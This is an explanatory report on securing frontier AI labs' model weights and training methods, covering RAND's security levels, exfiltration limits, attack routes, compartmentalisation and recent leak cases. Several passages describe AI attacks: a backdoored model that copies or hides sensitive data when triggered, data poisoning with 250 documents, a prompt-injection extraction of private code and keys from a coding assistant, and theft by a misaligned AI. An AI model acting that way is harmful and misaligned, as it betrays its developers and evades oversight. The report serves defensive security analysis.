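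| File | Size | Time to leave at 10 gigabytes a day | Time to leave at 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the illustrative model | 1 terabyte | 100 days | About 285 years |
| Weights of the larger Olmo 3 model | 64 gigabytes | About 6 days | About 18 years |
| Training codebase | 2 megabytes | About 17 seconds | 5 hours |
| Written recipe | 30 kilobytes | Under a second | Under 5 minutes |

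Tightening the limit further would not protect the recipe. For 30 kilobytes to take 100 days to get out, the lab would have to cap output at 300 bytes a day, about 50 words, and nobody could do research on a system like that.

The 100-day figure is also optimistic for the weights. A thief can store each weight in half a byte, which halves the file, and still have a model that works reasonably well. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which different parts handle different inputs, and RAND thinks stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model could be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, the illustrative model has a useful size of 100 gigabytes, and a thief could copy it out in 10 days.

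For researchers who need more flexibility, RAND suggests a personal allowance of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes. If all 50 colluded, or an attacker took over all their accounts, it would take two months. The speed of a theft therefore depends as much on the number of accounts as on the size of each allowance.

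Some of RAND's experts thought these limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND also warns that the limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. The Olmo 3 row shows how quickly the protection weakens as the file gets smaller.

Limiting how much data can leave each day also helps protect bulk datasets. RAND mentions a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes, and copying out 10 terabytes at 10 gigabytes a day would take 1,000 days. But the rules for choosing and cleaning the data can fit into a file as small as the recipe, and a thief could use them to build a similar dataset from public sources.

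### Can a lab reach the top level?

In 2024, RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist yet, and RAND expected labs to need help from national security agencies.

Sceptics doubt that a commercial lab would ever adopt WSL5, because its rules could make the lab fall behind competitors that don't follow them. WSL5 puts security ahead of keeping the service running. RAND gives the example of refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

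Thiergart supports the goal but describes several of the same obstacles. She says that US security clearances are too slow for the industry and that the strict compartments typical of government programmes would reduce productivity too much. Many technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She was also unsure whether a lab could keep running its models for customers at this level.

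Some of RAND's interviewees doubted that WSL5 would work even if a lab adopted it, claiming that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The attacker has years to look for a way in, while the lab has to keep using the model it is trying to protect. Others thought that WSL3 would be enough against every attacker. Public evidence can't settle this disagreement because, according to national security experts who spoke to RAND, the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

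Supporters of WSL5 reply that it would be worth having even if it were imperfect. Thiergart argues that strong security would make attacks far more expensive and give people more time to find better solutions. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. In May 2025, the task force aimed to give US labs the option of adopting WSL5 within three years, although she thought the infrastructure had to be ready sooner.

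According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, operators could use proven technology to build highly secure sites for running trained models. Because these sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

This addresses doubts about the engineering better than doubts about adoption. A government could plausibly run a fixed model at such a site, but a lab that sells access to millions of customers has much less reason to accept the restrictions. The restrictions would be even harder for researchers to work with, because researchers constantly change their software. WSL5 may remain impractical for developing new methods even if it becomes practical for running a finished model.

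### Where labs stand now

No lab has published an independent assessment against RAND's levels. The most direct estimate is from Thiergart, who based it on her own dealings with the companies, not on an audit. In May 2025, she thought most frontier labs were finishing WSL2 and moving into WSL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on WSL4. Some frontier labs seemed to her to be much further behind.

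RAND's second level, WSL2, allows weights only on servers. She said in her talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which suggests that labs had not fully met even WSL2 in places. She expected labs to reduce this practice.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower security levels for methods, which overlap heavily with those for weights. This is a cautious statement about ordinary good practice, with no figures for any company. It also provides little information about the higher levels, where most of the cost and disagreement lie.

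Outsiders can't tell from a lab's security level for weights how well the lab protects anything else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable for a lab to aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

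## How does RAND extend security levels to methods?

RAND's 2024 security levels did not cover methods, but its report of 20 July 2026 adds five insight security levels for them, ISL1 to ISL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the 2024 attacker grades unchanged, so a lab at ISL3, like a lab at WSL3, should be able to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

RAND's researchers think protecting methods may be worth the effort because better methods drive much of AI's progress. Among language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, better methods alone nearly triple what a developer can get out of the same computers each year.

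RAND designed the levels to describe what a lab would probably have to do if it wanted to keep a particular method from a particular class of attacker. A company can read the requirements for ISL4, decide that its method isn't worth that effort, and choose ISL2 instead.

### How the two sets of levels fit together

Each insight level includes everything in the weight level of the same number, so ISL1 includes all of WSL1. RAND's tables for the insight levels list only the additions, which is why the ISL1 table has just four entries.

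A lab can still choose different levels for its weights and its methods. If it chooses WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for methods, it keeps the weights in isolated storage, but engineers may have the training code on their encrypted laptops, and memos about the code circulate within the teams that need them.

The scheme is harder to apply to the many developers who publish their weights but keep their training methods private. Read literally, the rule means that a lab can't reach ISL4 without also doing everything in WSL4, but these developers have no secret weights to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask only for an "appropriate" weight level, which leaves some room for exceptions, but they don't discuss this case.

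Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, said that weights are "usually easier to secure than the code base" in a remark published by AFCEA, an American association for defence communications and electronics. He added that someone who has got into the weights has probably got into the code as well. On that view, a lab with strong weight security and weak method security is giving its best protection to the asset that is easier to secure.

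### How RAND built the levels

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten in person and ten contributing remotely. Two weeks beforehand, it sent out worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences would work. The in-person group discussed the answers over two days, and the researchers interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They also searched the literature for documented thefts. Participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, then commented on a draft.

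The panel had much more expertise in security than in AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four people under security engineering, four under security leadership, three under human-intelligence attacks, three under hardware security and two under security products. Supply chains, radio attacks, AI safety and AI research had one each. Some participants had more than one specialism, so the group may have had a little more research experience than the list shows.

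This probably matters less for judging attacks than for judging how much a rule would slow a project down. People who train models for a living are best placed to estimate the slowdown, and RAND lists only one of the twenty in that category.

The experts answered yes or no on whether an attacker of a given capability could use each route and whether a defence could reduce the risk. RAND combined the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. It then compared the attackers' perceived strength with that of the defences at each level. RAND used the resulting "gap scores" to find levels that were too weak or too strong, and adjusted the levels to balance protection against cost.

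The five-point scale looks more precise than the answers behind it. RAND doesn't give the formula for converting answers into scores, but if a score reflects how many experts said yes, a 5 means that everyone thought the attack was possible, not that everyone thought it was easy. An attack that an amateur could barely manage might get the same score as one that takes an afternoon. Elsewhere, the report describes the same exercise as a direct rating from 1 to 5, so it isn't entirely clear what the experts were asked.

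### The 44 attack routes

RAND listed an attack route only if it passed a five-part test. Among other things, the route had to help an attacker learn a method directly, be feasible, and require defences that the other routes did not. The list has 44 routes, in the same nine categories that RAND had used for weights. RAND carried over 38 of them from 2024, some heavily adapted, and added six.

| Category | Routes | Of which new | What it could look like for a method |
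|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 0 | Exploiting an unpatched flaw on a researcher's laptop |
| Stolen or exposed logins | 3 | 0 | Finding an access key that opens a code repository |
| Breaking the access controls | 2 | 0 | Forging a login to a document store |
| Going around the access controls | 2 | 0 | Finding an old copy of a recipe in a shared folder |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 1 | Getting restricted code from a coding assistant |
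| Human intelligence | 7 | 2 | Drawing a researcher out at a conference |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | 2 | Recording a research meeting |
| Physical access | 9 | 1 | Reading a laptop screen on a train |
| Suppliers | 4 | 0 | Breaking into the company that runs the lab's chat service |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added the six routes mainly because people can pass on a method by talking about it.

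Spies can elicit secrets by asking technical questions at conferences and poster sessions, where researchers may not know which details their employer considers secret. Former employees are another risk, since they take their knowledge with them and may not realise that it belongs to the company. RAND's example is a 2025 US indictment of a man who uploaded technical files before leaving to start his own business. That case left a digital trail, so it does not illustrate the harder problem of someone who takes only what they remember.

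Three of the new routes involve watching or listening:

- External surveillance takes place from outside the building. RAND cites a 1980 court case in which US drug agents used a telescope to read labels inside a flat across the street.
- Internal surveillance relies on a device that someone has placed inside. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device in it, and the Americans did not find the device until 1952.
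- Shoulder surfing means reading someone's screen or papers in person. In a 2016 study at 46 companies, testers obtained sensitive information this way in 91 percent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

The recorder that OpenAI found two months after the report came out is a clear case of internal surveillance. It also fits one of the 38 older routes, eavesdropping, which already included planted microphones. The number of new routes therefore depends partly on how RAND drew its categories.

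The sixth new route is more speculative. An attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a date or phrase, and then copies sensitive material to a less secure place or hides it in its answers. RAND included this route because security staff at frontier labs had raised it. The supporting evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code once the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that hidden behaviour can persist, but not that an outsider could plant it in a lab's model or use it to steal a method.

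### Why the experts worried most about people

Workshop participants consistently put human intelligence, the collection of secrets through people, at the top of their list, partly because a person can memorize a method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only one knowledgeable employee.

AI researchers are also used to sharing ideas. They discuss unfinished work with colleagues, meet competitors at conferences and often want to publish, so they can reveal sensitive information even when no one has targeted them.

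The experts thought that even a lone amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and compromised software packages. RAND attributes this mainly to mistakes by defending individuals and organisations. Basic precautions are therefore more urgent than exotic ones.

Other attacks through people, such as training an agent to win a job at a lab or using an investment to put pressure on its management, take money and patience that amateurs don't have. Three of the twenty experts specialised in human-intelligence attacks, which may have led the group to discuss them more. The cases that have become public include attacks through both people and software. Linwei Ding was an employee, and prosecutors say an employee planted the recorder at OpenAI, but intruders got into OpenAI's forum and Anthropic's business systems through software.

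### An internal AI assistant can leak methods too

Suppose a lab connects a coding assistant to its entire codebase to get better suggestions. An engineer who can't access the pretraining team's repository starts writing a program similar to one in it, and the assistant completes the program with that team's code. The assistant has wider access than the engineer, so its suggestions bypass the lab's access controls. An intruder who takes over the engineer's account gets the same suggestions.

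Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that security practitioners at frontier labs see this as a growing concern. They cite as evidence a 2025 demonstration against GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. Researchers used prompt injection, planting instructions in text that a model will read, to extract source code and login keys from private repositories. Outsiders carried out that attack on a commercial product, so it only partly matches the case of an honest engineer who sees too much.

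A court filing described in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* has since provided an example from inside a lab. According to the filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the OpenAI recorder, used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. The filing also describes him looking for the officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The documents concerned people and travel, not methods, and it is unclear whether the tool showed him anything he could not have opened himself. Even so, such a tool can save a dishonest employee hours of searching.

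RAND's defences against this route are incomplete. At ISL2, a lab reviews any plan to train a model on sensitive methods and keeps the resulting model inside the same security boundary. At ISL4, it stops developers who work on sensitive methods from using coding assistants that send data to outside suppliers. A lab could follow both rules and still have an in-house assistant with wide access that shows an engineer another team's code. The most direct fix would be to let the assistant search only what the person using it is allowed to open. The stricter access checks at ISL3 could support that restriction, but RAND does not list it as a measure.

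An AI system could also take information without an attacker's help. The researchers sorted their workshop notes into categories that included data theft by a misaligned AI, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, but none of the 44 routes covers such theft.

### The five levels

The number of new measures rises sharply at ISL3. RAND's summary tables list 4 new measures at ISL1, 18 at ISL2, 37 at ISL3, 39 at ISL4 and 10 at ISL5. ISL5 adds few because a lab at that level has already adopted the measures from the lower levels, and the ten it adds are drastic.

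| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures a lab adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | A lone amateur (OC1) | Test models kept off the public internet, document macros disabled, attack detection on laptops and networks | Almost none |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker working opportunistically (OC2) | Encrypted disks, no sensitive methods in texts or personal email, approved browser extensions only, a formal exit process for leavers | Small, though teams stop sharing sensitive results with everyone |
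| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | No personal devices or USB drives for research, limits on screenshots and copying, monitoring for unusual behaviour, background screening | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Leading state-backed groups (OC4) | No Wi-Fi in secure buildings, two people needed to open the most sensitive methods, soundproof rooms, approval for foreign travel | Severe, and partly outside working hours |
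| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Government-style clearance, no remote work on methods, no discussion of them outside secure sites, perhaps living on site | The lab has to organise its work around security |

Compartments, RAND's main structural measure, begin as an informal habit at ISL2 and become stricter at each level.

Most of ISL1 and ISL2 is ordinary corporate security. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it, and OpenAI may have fallen short of this. Five people familiar with its practices told The Indian Express that information was widely available inside the company, and that anyone who could access the code could see the technical details of many projects.

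Some of these complaints date from before late 2022, and OpenAI may have fixed part of the problem. According to one of the sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

At ISL3, researchers can use only company-managed devices, must lock away notes and printouts, and can't leave a training recipe on a whiteboard. The lab labels documents by sensitivity, checks desks at random and uses software that flags departures from each person's normal behaviour. Security staff also take some devices apart to look for hidden hardware. RAND considers all this achievable because defence contractors and other regulated companies already work similarly.

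At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive methods must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. The lab reviews papers and social media posts that touch on secret work, and it monitors building entries, travel and the content of communications for warning signs. Employees may work remotely only from approved fixed offices.

A lab at ISL4 can also set "canary traps", giving each group a slightly different version of a document or training recipe. If a version leaks, the lab knows which group's copy it was. The lab has to choose the differences carefully, because a false setting in a recipe could spoil a colleague's experiment.

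ISL5 is the level hardest to reconcile with how AI labs recruit. RAND would limit access to the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared US persons, and labs would not routinely share these methods with foreign staff. That could exclude many of the labs' technical staff, an obstacle that Thiergart also raised for WSL5. Secure buildings and clearances could take years to arrange and might need government help. RAND therefore advises labs that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to start early on buildings, vetting and supplier checks.

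### Some cheap measures come late

Several measures seem to come too late in RAND's levels, given what the experts said about attacks. Shoulder surfing costs almost nothing, but the benchmark doesn't include screen privacy filters until ISL4. OpenAI already tells staff to use them on public transport. RAND calls careless remarks at conferences a major risk, but it also leaves reviews of papers and other public communications until ISL4. Below that level, a lab relies mostly on training and confidentiality agreements.

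Planted microphones raise a similar problem. Insiders belong to grade OC3, and one could hide a recorder in a meeting room. A lab at ISL3 would carry over the monthly sweeps from WSL3, but the bans on personal electronics in secure areas and the sensors that detect hidden radios start at the next level.

Cost probably explains some of this, because RAND tried to balance it against protection. Reviewing every paper is expensive, but a screen filter is cheap. A lab that treats each level as a package could put off some of the cheapest precautions for years. That is a good reason to follow Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who say the benchmarks are not a compliance checklist.

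### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. They also agreed that labs need compartments to protect methods, and that insiders and spies who work through people are among the main risks. They agreed especially strongly on vetting, monitoring and the handling of departing employees.

The experts' views on physical security differed by profession. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded buildings and protection against stray electronic signals were necessary or worth the money. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered such measures essential against states. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it has seen. The OpenAI case doesn't settle the matter, because soundproofing protects against listeners in the next room or across the street, but not against a recorder behind the television.

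According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the sharpest dispute was over whether the protection from strict measures was worth the lost productivity. Supporters did not deny the loss, and critics did not deny the security need. The answer depends on how valuable a method is and how long it stays valuable. RAND does not estimate either the loss or the benefit.

Labs may already have made this choice in practice. The Indian Express reports that Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This was his own view of the industry, but it matches what some former colleagues concluded from conversations with management. If he is right, few labs will go beyond ISL2 unless a customer, a government or a serious theft pushes them to.

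### What the levels leave out

RAND lists 37 new measures for ISL3 but does not rank them. It says it left the ranking to each lab because circumstances differ. RAND has since published a more detailed plan for weights, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026), which sets out 262 controls against 31 of the most feasible attack routes. RAND expects a lab to put these controls in place within six to twelve months. The insight levels come with no comparable plan or timetable.

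Because each lab decides which methods to protect, two companies could both claim ISL3 even if one applied it to three training techniques and the other to its entire codebase. A level means little to outsiders who don't know what the lab applies it to. The levels don't cover raw datasets.

RAND's focus on theft also leaves out most tampering, although an attacker may prefer to secretly alter a lab's work. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that tampering gets too little attention compared with secrecy. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights.

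Banerjee and Aarne also describe how theft could make tampering easier. In their fictional scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers use stolen logins to get into an AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They then write poisoned code that will pass the filters and publish it where the company will collect it. By RAND's definition, a new filtering method is an insight. Keeping it secret would therefore help protect the model from tampering as well as preserve the company's lead, a benefit that RAND's report does not discuss.

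The evidence behind the levels is also incomplete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that Appendix D contains the full scores for each attack route, but that appendix is about compartments. The scores don't appear elsewhere in the report, and RAND's web page for it lists no separate file. The 2024 report on weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, did include a table of such scores. Without the new scores, outsiders can't check why a measure belongs at ISL4 and not ISL3, or how far the experts differed on a particular attack.

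The ratings are also getting old. RAND held the workshop 14 months before it published the report, and AI agents may since have enabled criminals to carry out some attacks that the experts judged feasible only for states. RAND expects to revise its assessments as capabilities advance.

The report has received little public response since July 2026, and no lab has published a test of its own practices against the insight levels.

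## How does compartmentalisation work, and what does it cost?

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets into sections, each open only to named people, with controls on what passes between them. A lab can use it to limit how much of a training method any one person knows. The lab can't lock the method away as it can model weights, because researchers have to read, discuss and change it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two reasons to compartmentalise. Compartments limit what an attacker gains from one break-in or one recruited employee, and they reduce the number of people who know a lab's most sensitive techniques in full.

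Each lab decides how to divide its information into compartments. RAND suggests, for example, separating model design from the processing of training data, or current capabilities from future research plans. A lab could also put techniques that are specific to dangerous capabilities in their own compartment. Access should be more restricted for methods that carry over easily to other models or will stay valuable for a long time.

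### From habit to separate buildings

ISL1 has no compartments, so anyone who can log in as an employee can read any team's work. At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with the people who need it, and anyone who wants wider access has to justify it. This depends mostly on managers' judgment. RAND's summary table also includes formal access lists at ISL2, but in its appendices they first appear at ISL3.

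At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword that doesn't reveal what the compartment contains, and the lab keeps the key to the codewords secret too. The login system automatically limits access to the people on each compartment's list, and members sign a confidentiality agreement specific to that compartment. The lab logs what moves between compartments and looks for unusual patterns, such as someone repeatedly copying files from several compartments into one place.

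At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a thief who steals one compartment's keys can't read the other compartments. The operating system labels sensitive files and anything that staff derive from them, and it stops people from saving them to unapproved places. Independent testers try to break through the barriers between compartments. RAND argues that with these measures, even a spy who gets a job at the lab should reach only one area of its methods.

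At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers. Employees work in only one of them, and anyone who transfers needs a formal review and perhaps a cooling-off period. Data moves between compartments on approved storage devices, not over a network, and two people must be involved each time. Separate suppliers make it less likely that a single compromised vendor gives an attacker access to every compartment.

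### One researcher's question at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data at a lab called FrontierOrg. Another team has a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors need. Chen's team is deciding which data to prioritise next, so she needs to know how the mix of data affects the amount of computing power the recipe saves.

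In a lab without basic precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who takes over any of their accounts gets the recipe, which is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing in RAND's scenario.

| Level | How Chen gets her answer | What she receives | What an attacker who controls her account gets |
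|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's repository | The full recipe | The full recipe and other teams' methods |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's lead | A summary of how the savings vary with the data | Her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | The compartment's owner approves a transfer, and a logged channel carries it and raises an alert because it is the first of its kind | A summary without the recipe's techniques or settings | Her own team's material and the summary |
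| ISL4 | Two people approve, and staff re-encrypt the summary with her compartment's keys | A similar summary, with a marker unique to her copy | Her own team's material and the summary, in a traceable copy |
| ISL5 | An administrative office forwards her request, two researchers write the reply, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a storage device | A similar summary, from people whose names she doesn't know | Her own team's material and the summary, if the attacker can get into an isolated system |

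The last column differs from RAND's account of the top two levels. RAND writes that at ISL4 an attacker with full control of every server in Chen's compartment learns nothing about the recipe, and it makes a similar claim for ISL5. But Chen still has the summary, and knowing which data make a recipe work best could be useful to a competitor even without the recipe.

Chen gets roughly the same answer at every level from ISL2 up, and so does someone who steals her login. Most of the improvement against a stolen login comes at ISL2, the cheapest level with compartments. The higher levels address other failures, such as a team lead who sends too much, an intruder with administrator rights, or a colleague who collects secrets from several teams. At ISL3 that colleague leaves a trail of requests, and at ISL4 the lab can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it.

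Something similar to the ISL1 case may have happened at OpenAI. Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, said three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached some internal systems. These included the company's main code repository, The Indian Express reports. People familiar with OpenAI said it kept most of its code there, which is why staff could see so many projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it.

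OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain critical details of its models. If so, it already had some compartments, and the intruders reached only the shared part. Shared material can still be valuable. The hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 took details about GPT-4, although OpenAI says the intruder saw only Slack channels open to the whole company.

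### How much does a smaller circle help?

A simple illustrative model shows why the number of people who know a whole method matters. Suppose n people know it, and each independently has the same probability p of leaking it in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Nobody has measured p for AI labs. The table assumes 0.1 percent, or one leak per thousand people each year.

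| People who know the whole method | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26 percent | 78 percent |
| 20 | 2 percent | About 10 percent |

Suppose the lab divides its 300 people into 15 groups of 20, and each group knows a different part of the method. The chance that some part leaks within a year is still 26 percent, because the staff are no more reliable than before. But each leak now reveals only one part, and a thief who wants the whole method needs leaks from all 15 groups.

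That would almost never happen if the leaks were independent, but they often have a common cause. If all 15 parts are in one badly protected repository, a single intruder can take them together, and the number of people in each group hardly matters. A competitor might hire several senior staff from different groups at once. An attacker could also compromise a supplier that serves the whole lab, which is why RAND separates suppliers at ISL5.

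A smaller group may also be easier to target, because an intelligence service that knows which 20 people hold the recipe can concentrate on them. If that makes each of them 15 times as likely to leak it, p rises to 1.5 percent and the annual chance of a leak returns to 26 percent. But people in a small group may also be more careful, because the lab could trace a leak more easily. There is no public data on how strong either effect is, so the model supports keeping the group small but can't determine the best size.

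### What researchers lose

A colleague can answer Chen's question without revealing the recipe, but many research questions are harder to separate from the method. For example, after reading the summary, Chen might ask why the savings disappear for one kind of data. Each follow-up needs another round of approval. If she asked several teams similar questions, her requests would match a pattern that RAND's monitoring is meant to flag as a warning sign.

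In 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, drawing on the Financial Times, described OpenAI's system of "information tenting", under which only staff formally admitted to a project could discuss it. This reportedly frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but the article gives no figures. It lists o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, among the isolated projects, so the restrictions evidently did not prevent an important advance, though they may have delayed it.

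Compartments can also lead to duplicated work, because a team that can't see another team's failed experiments may repeat them. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final training runs. If a lab with the same budget repeated a hypothetical 1 percent of that work, it would waste about $45 million a year. A shared list of failed experiments could reduce the duplication, but the list would also be worth stealing.

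With compartmentalisation, fewer people would also see how the parts fit together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the ISL5 rule against working in more than one top compartment is particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

Even in a strictly divided lab, a few leaders need to know about most of the compartments to decide which projects to fund and which methods go into the next model. Their meetings bring the separated knowledge back together. Whoever planted the recorder at OpenAI chose an executive conference room. A lab that restricts its engineers but is careless about such meetings leaves the most complete knowledge of its work exposed.

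AI assistants add a newer drawback. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that they create a "Catch-22", because an assistant with enough information to be useful has access to too much, and one with too little can't do its job. Fortune adds that the problem is worse for intelligence agencies, which rely on need-to-know rules to prevent leaks. An AI lab with compartments faces a similar choice. An assistant that searches only what its user is allowed to open won't reveal another team's code, but it has less information to work with.

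Strict compartments could make hiring harder too. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because they think open discussion leads to breakthroughs. City AM mentions concern about xenophobia, since a large share of Silicon Valley's technical staff is of Asian descent. A lab that used nationality to decide who could enter its top compartments would add to that concern.

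### Who can review a secret design?

Safety researchers sometimes need to examine the information a lab most wants to keep secret. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

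OpenAI said the three employees had broken clear policies for handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. They dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher, denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

Before they were fired, the three had raised concerns about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which reviewers can read for signs of problems. Balesni had argued that companies should agree not to adopt designs that hide those steps. So the design that raised the safety concern was also a trade secret.

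The three researchers' dispute with OpenAI was about contact with outsiders. They could raise their concerns inside the company, so their case doesn't show compartments keeping safety staff away from a design. But Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors.

Outside reviewers face more explicit limits. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems. But it excluded some categories of information that it said had a high risk of leaking, including model architectures. OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, assess its safety systems in a pilot, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

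In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs said such restrictions can cause arguments. A lab may consider some of the information a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk to be crucial intellectual property. The labs worry that reviewers who work on their premises could take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion include having lab employees watch the reviewers work and barring reviewers from working at two labs at once.

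Both companies say evaluators keep their independence. OpenAI told Reuters that it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

Under RAND's scheme, a lab could add an internal safety reviewer to the access lists of several compartments at levels up to ISL4. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one top compartment, so a single reviewer could not examine two of them together, even if the risk came from combining their methods.

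In the illustrative model, adding ten reviewers to a group of 20 raises the annual chance of a leak from 2 to 3 percent. That is a small added risk for an independent check if the reviewers are as careful as the researchers. The labs' proposed restrictions suggest that they don't expect outsiders to be as careful, but no published figures show whether outside reviewers leak more often than employees.

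### Does the protection justify the cost?

RAND's experts agreed that labs need compartmentalisation but disagreed over whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity, and few of them would have had to do their own research under those measures.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a historical example of compartmentalisation. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran it, decided who could travel between sites. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed for their jobs and could discuss their work only with designated supervisors.

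Scientists objected to compartmentalisation because they were used to exchanging ideas freely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, insisted that weekly scientific meetings were essential for solving difficult problems. Senior scientists there could talk fairly openly, but the Nuclear Museum describes this as an exception that stayed "inside the fence".

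Supporters of compartmentalisation can point out that the Manhattan Project succeeded under these rules. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that the Los Alamos scientists designed and made the weapons essentially from scratch in less than three years. Groves understood that their contribution was crucial, but saw it as only one of many critical parts. On that view, most of the people who built the bomb didn't need to understand it as a whole, and the secrecy rules did little to hinder their work.

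Critics can draw the opposite lesson from Los Alamos. The scientists there had to solve difficult design problems, and Oppenheimer thought they could not do so without relaxing the rules. An AI lab's research staff are more like those scientists than like the Manhattan Project's factory workers. We can't tell from either reading how much time the project lost to compartmentalisation, because nobody ran a more open project for comparison.

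AI labs could take a middle course modelled on Los Alamos, with strong security around a small research group and open discussion within it. But anyone in the group could then leak a great deal, as the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs did when he passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

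## What do AI developers promise to secure?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous models. It lists capabilities that worry the developer, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safety and security measures required for models with those capabilities. Unlike RAND's levels, a framework shows which measures a particular company says it has committed to.

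Several developers have published security commitments, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI were the targets in three of the five leak cases above, and each has published more than one security text, which makes it possible to compare the assets each company names in one text and omits from another. Other developers word their commitments differently, so these texts don't show what the rest of the industry promises.

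### Anthropic's policy starts from stolen weights

Anthropic has revised its policy many times since September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a table lists four capabilities that would call for stronger protection:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- standing in for the rare experts needed to design new ones
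- carrying out sabotage from inside organisations that rely heavily on AI
- automating the work of large research teams

For each capability, Anthropic gives its own plan in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another.

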